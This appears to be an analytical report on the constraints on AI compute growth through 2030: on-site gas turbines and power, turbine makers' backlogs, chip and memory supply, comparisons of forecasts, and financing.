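Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, was the first to power a large AI datacentre with its own gas turbines, according to Patel. In 2024 it turned an idle appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a datacentre called Colossus. xAI says the conversion took 122 days. The grid could not supply enough power that quickly, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. Patel thinks it chose the site partly because a gas line was already there. The county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after the first ones arrived.

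For its second datacentre, Colossus 2, xAI put turbines across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued, alleging that xAI had unlawfully installed and run dozens of them (Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit*). The plant allegedly emits over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which contribute to smog, and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer (Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*).

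The dispute is partly about whether a turbine on a trailer is a vehicle or a power plant. xAI argued that its turbines were "mobile sources", which would have exempted them from the permits that fixed plants need. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Judge Debra Brown rejected this argument on October 30, 2026, and let the case continue. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

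The US government has sided with xAI. Earlier in October, the judge rejected the Justice Department's attempt to end the case, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the lawsuit (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

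SpaceX also faces a possible fine of $6.1 million over the Mississippi datacentre, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). A gigawatt of AI capacity earns that much rent in four or five hours, so fines of this size will not stop anyone from starting turbines before the permits arrive. A court order to switch the turbines off would cost far more.

### Why AI companies can afford expensive power

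An Nvidia H100 costs about $1.40 an hour over five years, counting the chip, server, networking, building, staff and electricity. Patel says doubling the price of its power would raise the total to about $1.50, which means electricity makes up around 7% of the cost. Elsewhere in the interview he puts energy at 10–15%, perhaps because he includes more than the electricity bill. Even at 15%, doubling the price would raise the total only to $1.61. AI companies were renting H100s for as much as $2.40 an hour in early 2026.

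The extra ten cents an hour adds up to $4,380 over five years. At $2.40 an hour, the chip earns that in 76 days. Paying double for electricity is therefore worthwhile if it gets the chip running at least two and a half months earlier, assuming the chip becomes obsolete on the same date either way.

The interviewer gave the cost of a large, efficient gas plant as $1,500 per kilowatt, and Patel said that AI companies could pay as much as $3,500. One gigawatt of AI capacity needs about 1.65 gigawatts of nameplate generation, which would cost about $2.5 billion at the lower price and $5.8 billion at the higher. The difference of $3.3 billion is about 7% of Patel's $50 billion figure for the whole gigawatt, and the datacentre would earn it back in three to four months.

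### Large gas turbines

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin blades that drive a generator. A combined-cycle plant also uses the exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine. It can turn about 60% of the gas's energy into electricity, compared with roughly 40% for a gas turbine alone.

Patel says only GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Japan's Mitsubishi make the turbines for combined-cycle plants. That list may be out of date, because ServerNews reports that South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of gas turbines ordered in the United States.

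The GE Vernova figures come from its July 2026 earnings call (GE Vernova (2026)), except the forecast for December, which comes from a later ServerNews report. The figures for the other two come from S&P Global, Jaffe (2026) and ServerNews.

| | GE Vernova | Siemens Energy | Mitsubishi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output a year | 20 GW since mid-2026 | about 24 GW (calculated) | no figure |
| Firm orders, mid-2026 | 53 GW | 69 GW | 35 GW (large turbines only) |
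| Orders and reservations together | 116 GW; at least 130 GW expected by December | 90–100 GW expected by September | no figure |
| Sold out | mostly, through 2030 | until fiscal 2028, with 2029 and 2030 filling quickly | no figure |
| Expansion | 24 GW a year in 2028, 30 GW in 2030 | more capacity in the US and elsewhere | upgrading its factories |

Siemens Energy's order backlog grew from about 60 gigawatts at the end of March to 69 at the end of June. It booked 15 gigawatts of new orders in that quarter, so by a rough calculation it delivered about 6 gigawatts.

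Siemens Energy had more firm orders than GE Vernova, although news reports often compare GE Vernova's 116 gigawatts with Siemens Energy's 69. GE Vernova's figure includes 63 gigawatts of reservations, in which customers pay to hold a production slot and place the order later. GE Vernova books the order only once the project has a firm schedule, including a gas pipeline and a construction company to build the plant.

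GE Vernova would need almost six years to build the turbines it has under contract if it made 20 gigawatts' worth a year. Installing and testing a large turbine can take another 18 months. Chief executive Scott Strazik told analysts that turbines shipped in 2030 and 2031 would start running in 2032 and 2033. A datacentre developer who orders a large turbine now will get no electricity from it this decade.

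Prices have also risen. Utility Dive reports that in late 2025 an analyst estimated the cost of US gas turbine orders at $2,500 per kilowatt, and Strazik called this a fair picture of the market. ServerNews reports that GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be nearly 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025. Some of that increase comes from customers choosing smaller turbines and buying more equipment with each one. Even so, $1,500 per kilowatt now looks too low for a new plant in the United States.

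### Blades, castings and caution

Turbine blades work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. Fine channels carry cooling air through the blades, and a foundry often has to grow each blade as a single crystal. Few foundries can do this reliably. The discs and shafts are large forgings, which also come from specialised suppliers.

GE Vernova's own factories are easier to expand. It had installed 325 new machines in them by July and expected to have about 400 by the end of 2026. It hired workers about a year early so that they could train alongside experienced staff. Industrial Info puts the cost of expanding GE Vernova's main turbine plant, in Greenville, South Carolina, at $160 million, about half the price of one EUV machine. The next increase in turbine production, to 24 gigawatts a year in 2028, depends on castings and forgings that will arrive in 2027.

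Turbine makers' caution has also limited output. They built up capacity for a boom around 2000 that soon collapsed, and GE and Siemens cut thousands of jobs when orders slumped again in the late 2010s. GE Vernova signed 8 gigawatts of new gas contracts in the first quarter of 2025 and more than twice as much in the fourth (GE Vernova (2025)). Yet in late 2025 it still saw no justification for making more than 20 gigawatts a year, according to Utility Dive, though by July 2026 it was planning for 30.

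This resembles ASML's change of mind in the same year, and here too customers are carrying some of the risk. Down payments from GE Vernova's customers cover the whole cost of its expansion. The company's largest turbines need a major overhaul every four years, so it also expects to use the extra capacity for repairs in the mid-2030s, which would give the factories work even if new orders collapsed.

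Large turbines are unlikely to reach datacentres much faster, however. Strazik thinks supply will match demand over the next five or six years, so he has little reason to expand far beyond 30 gigawatts. Only about 20% of the capacity GE Vernova has under contract is for datacentres. Most of the rest will go to utilities and other traditional customers, and some of it will supply datacentres through the grid.

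### Smaller turbines

An aeroderivative turbine is an aircraft engine adapted to drive a generator. It is less efficient than a combined-cycle plant but much quicker to install, taking around six months. Strazik gave the example of a customer who receives aeroderivatives two years before a large turbine. Since the large turbine also takes a year longer to install, the aeroderivatives can provide power for three years before it is ready.

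Makers of aeroderivative turbines also have backlogs. In the second quarter of 2026, GE Vernova took orders for 61 aeroderivatives and shipped 16, and it took orders for 52 large turbines and shipped 13, so the two backlogs were growing at about the same rate. Aeroderivatives also need high-quality blades, and airlines need the same kind of parts for their jet engines.

New companies are entering the turbine market. Boom Supersonic, a start-up developing a supersonic airliner, is working with Crusoe on turbines for datacentres. Other manufacturers make small industrial turbines, which are cheaper and less efficient than the large ones. Patel says buyers who noticed the power shortage early reserved several kinds of turbine between 2023 and 2025 and now charge a premium to deploy them. A developer with enough money can therefore skip some of the queue, but this doesn't increase the total supply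 of turbines.

### Piston engines and fuel cells

Piston engines that burn gas or diesel can drive generators. Patel counts about ten makers of suitable medium-speed engines, and thinks that engine companies with falling sales to carmakers could use some of their capacity to make engines for datacentres. The cloud company Nebius is using ship engines to power a datacentre for Microsoft in New Jersey.

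These engines need no turbine blades, so their makers do not compete for the scarcest castings. An owner can also add them a few megawatts at a time. But they pollute more than a combined-cycle plant, and a gigawatt site needs many of them, all of which require regular maintenance.

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction without burning it. They emit very little nitrogen oxide, which makes an air permit easier to get. Patel says fuel cells from the US company Bloom Energy cost a little more than combined-cycle power, but Bloom can expand its factories quickly and soon earn back the investment. Bloom said in 2025 that it would double its production capacity to 2 gigawatts a year by the end of 2026. To supply 20 gigawatts from 2027 through 2030, it would have to average 5 gigawatts a year.

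GE Vernova is developing its own fuel cells and building an automated production line. It is still testing how long the cells last, which Strazik called the fundamental question for all fuel cells, and plans to start commercial talks in 2027. Its fuel cells will probably add little power before the end of the decade.

### Solar panels with batteries

Solar panels need no gas or air permit, but they need a lot of land and storage. Suppose a gigawatt of AI capacity draws 1.25 gigawatts around the clock, including cooling and losses. In a very sunny place, panels produce about a quarter of their nameplate capacity on average, so the site needs 5 gigawatts of panels, covering around 100 square kilometres. To supply the site for 16 hours, the batteries must store 20 gigawatt-hours. Several cloudy days would still shut the site down unless it had gas generators or a grid connection.

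A solar site with gas as a backup is more practical, since the panels save fuel on most days. Wind can also save fuel, although Patel notes that a developer might be able to count on only 15% of a wind farm's maximum output. At sites that run on gas, batteries also help by supplying power for the short time a spare generator needs to start.

### From nameplate capacity to working servers

The number of generators a site needs depends on the size of each one as well as their total capacity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer wants 300 megawatts of AI capacity and buys 30-megawatt aeroderivative turbines that each deliver 90% of their nameplate capacity.

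| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Servers | 300 MW |
| Add 25% for cooling and losses | 375 MW |
| Turbines running, at 27 MW each | 14 |
| Add one turbine under maintenance and one spare | 16 |
| Total nameplate capacity | 480 MW |

The site needs 1.6 megawatts of nameplate capacity for each megawatt of servers. A second spare would raise this to 1.7.

The ratio of nameplate capacity to server power is much worse with large turbines. A single 450-megawatt combined-cycle plant would deliver 405 megawatts, enough for the whole site. But the site would lose power whenever the plant stopped, so the developer would need a second one, bringing nameplate capacity to 900 megawatts, three times the server power. On the grid, thousands of customers share the spare plants. The need for a dedicated spare may be why Patel considers combined-cycle plants a poor choice for on-site power, even though they are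 the most efficient. They fit a multi-gigawatt campus better.

### Can on-site power reach hundreds of gigawatts by 2030?

SemiAnalysis tracks 16 makers of gas-fuelled generators and has counted hundreds of gigawatts of orders for datacentres. Patel expects each main technology to supply tens of gigawatts by the end of the decade, for a total of hundreds. Musk was less optimistic in an earlier interview with the same host, where he said the wait for a particular blade for the turbine he was looking at went beyond 2030.

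Musk's claim fits GE Vernova's figures well, but it applies to only some generators. In June 2026, Siemens Energy still had slots for 2029 and 2030. Engines and fuel cells don't need turbine blades. Patel replied that developers can use less efficient generators.

Deliveries may fall short of orders, though, and some buyers may have ordered more than they will use. The interviewer recalled a SemiAnalysis estimate that GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi could together make 60 gigawatts of large turbines a year. A large turbine has to ship by about mid-2029 to run by the end of 2030, which leaves three years of production, or 180 gigawatts. If datacentres get 20% of that, they will receive roughly 36 gigawatts.

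The other sources are harder to estimate. Strazik said he could not tell how much the makers of small generators would produce in five or six years. If small turbines, engines and fuel cells each add 20 to 40 gigawatts by 2030, on-site gas power reaches about 95 to 155 gigawatts of nameplate capacity. That is enough for roughly 60 to 95 gigawatts of AI capacity, or three to five years of US construction at the 2026 rate. Reaching "hundreds of gigawatts" would therefore require several of these industries to grow very quickly at once.

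Gas could also run short in some places. If 100 gigawatts of AI capacity drew 80% of its maximum power on average, it would use about 880 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Generators that are 40% efficient would burn about 2,200 terawatt-hours of gas, almost a fifth of US production, while combined-cycle plants would need only about an eighth of US production. ServerNews has reported that US datacentres will use more gas than most countries do.

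The United States could probably produce that much extra gas over several years, but new pipelines take time to build, and many sites have no large pipeline nearby. Higher demand would also raise gas prices, which AI companies could easily pay but households would notice in their heating bills. This could add to the local opposition that datacentres already face.

Air permits are a greater risk for individual sites than for total on-site power capacity. Patel says the Trump administration has made them much easier to get, and that developers can avoid a lot of red tape in rural Texas. But the Southaven case has continued despite the government's efforts to stop it, because the Clean Air Act lets citizens sue polluters themselves. Developers can reduce the risk by fitting equipment that removes nitrogen oxides, choosing fuel cells or building far from towns. Each of these adds cost or time,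 and AI companies can accept the extra cost more easily than the delay.

### Datacentres in orbit

Musk has proposed putting AI chips on satellites, where solar power is almost free and needs no air permit. But the satellites would use the same scarce chips as datacentres on the ground, so computing in orbit would not increase the number of chips. It would save on electricity, which is a small part of the total cost.

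Putting chips in space would also waste some of their working life. Patel says about 15% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips need attention after installation. A technician can fix some by unplugging them and plugging them back in, but others have to go back for repair. Musk argues that failures become rare after this early period, so engineers could find the faulty chips by testing on the ground. They would then have to take the tested system apart, launch it and restart it. If this took six months, a chip with a five-year life would lose 10% of it, when its computing was most valuable.

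Chips on different satellites would also have to exchange data constantly. On the ground, networking already makes up 15–20% of a cluster's cost, and satellites would need more expensive laser links. Patel expects orbital datacentres to make sense once chips are plentiful and energy and land are the main limits. He thinks chip supply might catch up with demand by about 2035.

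## Forecasts that put the limits together

Several forecasters have compared the inputs and named the one they expect to be scarcest. In August 2024, Epoch AI expected electricity to be the first limit on growth to 2030. In March 2026, Patel expected EUV machines to become the main limit in 2028 or 2029. Forecasts of quantity differ even more, ranging for 2030 from 25 gigawatts of new AI chips a year to Patel's ceiling of 200 gigawatts.

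### Epoch AI's study of 2024

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated how large a training run, the long calculation that produces an AI model, could be by 2030. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. The largest runs were growing fourfold a year. At that pace, they would reach about 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 2030, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took.

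Epoch AI compared separate estimates for four possible limits: power, chips, the amount of training data (such as text and images), and latency. Latency is the delay that arises because many steps of the calculation have to wait for earlier ones, however many chips a company has.

| Limit | Largest run possible in 2030, as a multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Power | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 5,000 to 250,000 |
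| Data | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Latency | 150,000 to 5 million |

The range for power was the lowest. Epoch AI assumed, in line with forecasts from utilities and analysts, that total US datacentre capacity would grow by about 15% a year, from 40 gigawatts to 90 in 2030. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. The company with the most capacity might use about a quarter of that, or 8 gigawatts, for one training run. A run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would need about 6, so Epoch AI judged it feasible.

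The United States will probably reach 30 gigawatts of AI capacity about four years earlier than Epoch AI forecast. It had roughly 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023. Builders added about 10 in 2025, and Patel expected another 20 in 2026. Epoch AI had deliberately assumed that power supply would grow only as fast as the utilities forecast. It noted that a company willing to pay for new power stations could get far more power, but thought this would take three to five years. xAI and others got power much faster by using smaller generators.

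Chip production also grew faster than planned. TSMC had announced that it would expand packaging by 60% a year through 2026, which would have brought it to about 87,000 wafers a month by the end of that year. It is now on track to reach 120,000–130,000 a month.

The main result is harder to check, because AI companies rarely disclose the size of their training runs.

### The forecast behind AI 2027

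Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated how much computing would be available in AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. Dean multiplied the yearly improvement in the average chip, a factor of 1.35, by the yearly growth in chip production, a factor of 1.65. The production figure came from packaging and HBM, which Dean expected to be the limits. Their production lines would double each year, but more difficult processes would cancel part of the gain.

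| End of year | Dean's forecast of all AI computing, in H100s | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | about 53 million on the current trend |
| 2027 | 100 million | not yet known |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives the outcome for 2025. The world's stock tripled that year, so about 13 million of the 20 million were new. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as high, they will add another 33 million.

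AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that, as of early 2026, computing was mostly on pace with the scenario, while the quantitative predictions as a whole were coming true at about 65% of the predicted speed. The largest training run was a possible exception to computing being on pace. The group was very unsure, but its best guess was that no company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025.

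Dean was less accurate about which inputs would be scarce, and did not expect wafers to slow AI chip production until after 2027, because AI had used at most 3% of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm output in 2023. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 12% in 2025. Epoch AI later found that the four largest AI chip designers did use about 12% of the world's advanced logic that year. But the combined figure for the two nodes did not show the coming shortage at 3 nm, where AI's share jumped to almost 60% in 2026.

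### Forecasts made in 2026

SemiAnalysis forecasts from the bottom up. Chiam and colleagues counted the wafers and memory that each planned chip would need and compared the totals with what the fabs could make. They concluded in March that the industry had entered a "silicon shortage phase", after earlier shortages of packaging and datacentre power. This method works well over the few years it takes to build a fab or a datacentre, because permits and equipment orders show what is coming, but much less well further ahead. Patel says the uncertainty by 2035 is so large that it is hard to make an estimate.

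Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario about European AI policy, projects that AI datacentres worldwide will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026 to about 370 by 2031. Annual growth slows from 2.2 times to 1.25 times, mainly because EUV machines limit chip production. As a check, the forecast uses Patel's figures to estimate that these machines could make 390–430 gigawatts of AI chips between 2026 and 2031 if they spent half their time on them.

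EUV machines alone would not slow growth that much. If the total grows by 25% to reach 370 gigawatts in 2031, builders add about 75 gigawatts that year. The estimate based on ASML's newer plan was that EUV machines could support 115–155 gigawatts of AI chips in 2030, so something else, such as memory or money, would have to limit the addition to 75 gigawatts.

The lowest forecast, from Enverus, is 25 gigawatts a year in 2030. *The Binding Constraint* (Haubert 2026) reports that Enverus expects AI to gain capacity mainly from new EUV machines and very little from phones and computers. This assumption largely explains the low figure. It was already wrong when Enverus published the forecast in June, because AI had taken a great deal of capacity from phones and computers by then.

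The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* forecasts that the world's datacentres will use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. The IEA's report a year earlier gave almost the same figure for 2030. The agency thinks bottlenecks have made faster near-term growth less likely, despite booming investment.

### Converting the forecasts to gigawatts

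These forecasts use five measures: the size of one training run, the total number of chips counted in H100s, total gigawatts, gigawatts added per year, and terawatt-hours. The table converts them where possible.

| Forecast | Result as published | In gigawatts of AI capacity | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | a training run 10,000 times GPT-4 | 30 in the US in 2030 | power, then chips |
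| Dean, 2025 | 62 GW at the end of 2027 | about 50 in total | packaging and HBM |
| Patel, 2026 | up to 200 GW of chips a year in 2030 | up to 200 a year | EUV machines |
| Enverus, 2026 | 25 GW of chips a year in 2030 | 25 a year | packaging at first, EUV later |
| Europe 2031 | 370 GW in 2031 | 300–370 in total; 60–75 added in 2031 | EUV machines |
| IEA, 2026 | 465 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025 | 53–85 added in five years | bottlenecks in general |

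Dean's figure appears to include cooling and other losses, so the table shows it divided by 1.25. Europe 2031 does not define its gigawatts. If they also include cooling, the lower figures apply.

The IEA range depends on how much of their maximum power the datacentres draw on average. The forecast increase of 465 terawatt-hours a year is equivalent to a constant draw of 53 gigawatts. If the new datacentres were all for AI and drew 80% of their maximum on average, that would power 53 gigawatts of servers after allowing for cooling. Experts told Epoch AI in 2024 that datacentres typically draw only 40–50%. At 50%, the same electricity would power 85 gigawatts of servers. Even 85 gigawatts is low if the United States alone is adding about 20 gigawatts a year.

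Converting H100s to gigawatts is even less certain. An H100 can draw 1.7 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so 20 million would draw 34 gigawatts. Dean assumed that chips sold in 2025 would do the same work with 0.75 kilowatts, which gives 15 gigawatts. Estimates of the actual total differ just as much. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, while Europe 2031 gives about 30 gigawatts for the same month.

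One forecast, Structure Research's *AI Data Centre Capacity Forecast to Reach 150 GW by 2030* (2026), cannot be converted. It starts from 2.3 gigawatts in July 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic together already had about twice that in March, so Structure Research must be counting something narrower.

### The sequence of shortages

Most accounts agree on the rough order in which inputs became scarce, but the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

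| Period | Scarcest input | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | packaging | Epoch AI's estimates; Nvidia's chief executive |
| 2025 | HBM | Epoch AI's estimates |
| late 2025 | power and datacentres | SemiAnalysis; Microsoft's chief executive |
| 2026 and 2027 | memory, 3 nm wafers and cleanrooms | Micron, SK Hynix and TSMC |
| from 2028 or 2029 | EUV machines | Patel's forecast |

The packaging and memory shortages are well documented. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. It became scarce even though US export controls had just shut out Chinese customers, who had been major buyers.

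The power shortage of 2025 is less certain. Patel's interviewer called power the bottleneck of that year, and Patel agreed that it had been one of several. But Epoch AI's figures suggest that memory was the bottleneck in the same months. Both can be right, because one company may lack a site for its chips while another lacks chips. Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity* collects overlapping complaints from executives. Altman said in February 2025 that OpenAI was out of GPUs. In October, Nadella said he had chips he could not plug in. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, listed power, land and the supply chain as constraints in February 2026.

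In April 2026, several news outlets exaggerated the datacentre delays, writing that half of the US capacity planned for the year would be late or cancelled. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) rejected the claim in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* and urged people to check each site's filings instead.

Reports of shortages in 2026 come from the suppliers themselves, who say that their fabs are full and that they have too little cleanroom space. Suppliers benefit from high prices, so they have a reason to exaggerate, but the steep rise in memory prices supports their claims.

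Only the step in which EUV machines become the main limit is still a forecast, and it comes mainly from one analyst, Patel. Europe 2031 reaches the same conclusion but relies partly on Patel's numbers, so it adds little independent support. ASML has admitted that it cannot fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, which is better evidence but does not prove that EUV machines will be scarcer than memory or money in those years.

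### Do shortages solve themselves?

Patel's interviewer pointed out that people kept predicting a bottleneck that would stop AI computing from growing, and the industry kept finding a way around it. Developers bought generators when the grid was too slow, and TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity every year when packaging ran short. On this view, a shortage raises prices, and high prices pay for new supply and for substitutes that nobody would have considered before. This is why Epoch AI's early estimate for power was too low.

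Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) takes the opposing view, that the supply of the remaining inputs grows too late. A company can rent a little more computing immediately, but if it wants much more, it has to wait for someone to build it.

| What the company needs | Its investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
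| Its own chips | up to $1 billion | half a year |
| A new datacentre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A major upgrade to a fab | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new advanced fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI used the rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in computing adds a year to the lead time. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing in 2025 and was multiplying that by 2.2 each year. At that rate, it would have reached $1 trillion around 2030. Because of the longer lead times, Epoch AI expected OpenAI to reach $1 trillion around 2035 instead, which means multiplying its computing by an average of about 1.5 each year.

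Growth in OpenAI's spending on computing has not slowed so far. An analysis from November 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, found that this spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. But the two companies can keep growing by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and growth in the industry's chip sales has already slowed from sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold.

Memory is an example of supply responding late to demand. According to Patel, people who followed AI closely could see in 2024 that new models would need much more memory, because the models keep longer texts in it while they work. Prices took about a year to reflect this. Memory makers took another three to six months to start building fabs, and a fab takes about two years to build, so the whole response takes around three and a half years.

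How quickly a supplier can expand matters so much because demand grows in the meantime. If the industry wants to add 1.9 times as many gigawatts each year as the year before, a packaging supplier with a one-year lead time has to foresee less than a doubling of demand. A memory maker that takes three and a half years to expand would have to foresee a ninefold increase and bet billions of dollars on it.

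Prices also give a weaker signal for some inputs than optimists assume. TSMC has raised its prices only modestly, and Patel says ASML has never raised the price of an EUV machine by more than the machine improved. He suggested that a speculator could pay ASML a billion dollars for the right to buy ten machines in two years, then sell that right once chipmakers realised they were short. ASML would at least learn from the payment that demand was coming, but Patel doubts it would agree to the deal.

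The optimists have been right about packaging and power, where builders could respond in a year or two. The pessimists have a stronger case for memory and EUV machines until at least 2028, because a large new fab started now would not help before then. After that, much depends on whether demand keeps growing this fast, since even the slowest suppliers will catch up if it slows.

### Why each supplier plans for less than its customers want

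Patel believes that each supplier trims its customers' forecasts. If so, the companies furthest from AI in the supply chain expand least. Suppliers also call SemiAnalysis's forecasts far too high, and when those forecasts prove right, they say the same about the next year's.

Growth rates in 2026 fit this account.

| Measure | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Capital spending of four large cloud companies, third quarter | 84% |
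| TSMC's capital spending | about 50% |
| ASML's sales | more than a third |
| World sales of chipmaking equipment | 23% |

Capital Regime Intelligence's *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence* reports the last figure, which is a forecast by the industry association SEMI. Caution does not explain the whole decline, because ASML and other equipment makers also serve fabs that make chips for cars, phones and appliances, and those markets are growing slowly or shrinking. Growth would therefore look smaller further up the supply chain even if no company lowered its forecast out of caution.

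Equipment makers have good reason to be careful, because their sales depend on how fast their customers grow. If chipmakers have 320 EUV machines and want 25% more capacity, they buy 80 more. The next year they have 400 and want only 10% more, so they buy 40. ASML's EUV sales fall by half although chip production is still rising. If chipmakers wanted no growth, they would buy only replacements.

ASML's behaviour in 2026 partly supports Patel's account. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its old peak until 2025, and ASML didn't announce its large increases until July 2026. The signal therefore took more than three years to reach ASML in full. ASML in turn gave Zeiss a forecast for DUV machines that was too low.

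But ASML's caution faded quickly once its customers placed orders and shared forecasts several years ahead. The 85 EUV machines it plans for 2027 will increase the number in use by about a quarter. TSMC's 3 nm output will grow by about as much that year, and DRAM output by a little less. ASML will then be expanding at least as fast as the chipmakers it supplies, though all of them will still be growing far more slowly than the AI companies want.

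Even when suppliers don't doubt demand, they limit their expansion to match the expected supply of other inputs. Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the number of 3 nm wafers it expects to have, since extra packaging lines would have nothing to package. This is sensible for each supplier, but it leaves the other inputs with little spare capacity when one shortage ends.

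### When money becomes the limit

All of this assumes that AI companies can keep paying. The five largest spenders will invest about $800 billion in 2026. If all of it went to AI, it would buy 20 gigawatts at about $40 billion per gigawatt, which is between the estimates for older and newer chips. The table shows what the same companies could buy in 2030 at different growth rates.

| Growth in spending each year after 2026 | Spending in 2030 | Gigawatts it would buy |
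|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.2 trillion | 29 |
| 30% | $2.3 trillion | 57 |
| 50% | $4.1 trillion | 101 |
| 70% | $6.7 trillion | 167 |

To pay for the 115–155 gigawatts that EUV machines will probably allow, spending would have to grow by about 55–67% a year until 2030 and reach $4.6–6.2 trillion. Spending is now growing by about 70% a year. If growth falls much below 55%, money will run short before EUV machines do, unless other buyers make up the difference or a gigawatt becomes much cheaper. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* reaches a similar view without these figures. It argues that growth can continue through the decade but names a change in investors' mood as one of the most credible reasons it might not.

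The companies can no longer pay for such growth from their own income. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the five companies' capital spending was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The rest has to come from savings, shareholders or lenders.

Tighter credit could therefore slow the growth of AI computing. If the five companies were relying on loans for $300 billion of their $800 billion investment in 2026 and lenders refused, spending would drop by more than a third, to roughly its 2025 level. Demand for chips would fall well below what suppliers are preparing for.

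AI companies briefly experienced this in late 2025. According to Patel, suppliers refused to sign new deals with OpenAI for about four months because they doubted it could pay. Shares of Oracle and CoreWeave, which were building datacentres for OpenAI, fell sharply. OpenAI then raised $110 billion, and the same suppliers were willing to sign again. The episode was too short to reduce the supply of chips.

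A longer credit squeeze would ease the shortages unevenly. Chipmakers would keep producing for a while because many orders for 2027 can't be cancelled. Orders for later years would fall first, and suppliers would postpone the fabs and machines meant for 2029 and 2030. If demand then recovered, the next shortage could be worse, as it was after memory makers stopped building in 2023.

### More computing from each chip

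Better chips and software can also relieve a shortage by letting the same amount of hardware serve more users. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compared this gain with the growth in demand. It estimated that in late 2025 the world's newest Nvidia chips, running a large open model, could produce 0.5 to 20 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) a second. The figure depended mostly on how much text each request contained. This capacity was growing by a factor of about 3.4 a year.

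Demand was probably between 0.2 and 4 billion tokens a second and was growing about tenfold a year, so the ratio of demand to supply was almost tripling each year. Even if supply started at five times demand, demand would overtake it within 18 months. The estimates are rough because Epoch AI had to infer demand from a few figures, such as Google's total traffic and the budgets of software engineers at large companies.

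Users can switch to smaller models, which soon match the abilities of today's best ones. But cheaper tokens also make new uses worthwhile, so efficiency can increase demand for chips. Patel argues that this has already happened with the H100. It can run GPT-5.4, a newer model, faster than it could run GPT-4, and customers will pay far more for the newer model's output.

Rental prices are a good sign of which effect is stronger. Patel calculates that if Nvidia could make unlimited numbers of its newest chips, competition from them would push the rent of an H100 down to about $1 an hour in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. In early 2026, some AI companies were instead signing two- or three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour, compared with a rent of about $2 in 2024.
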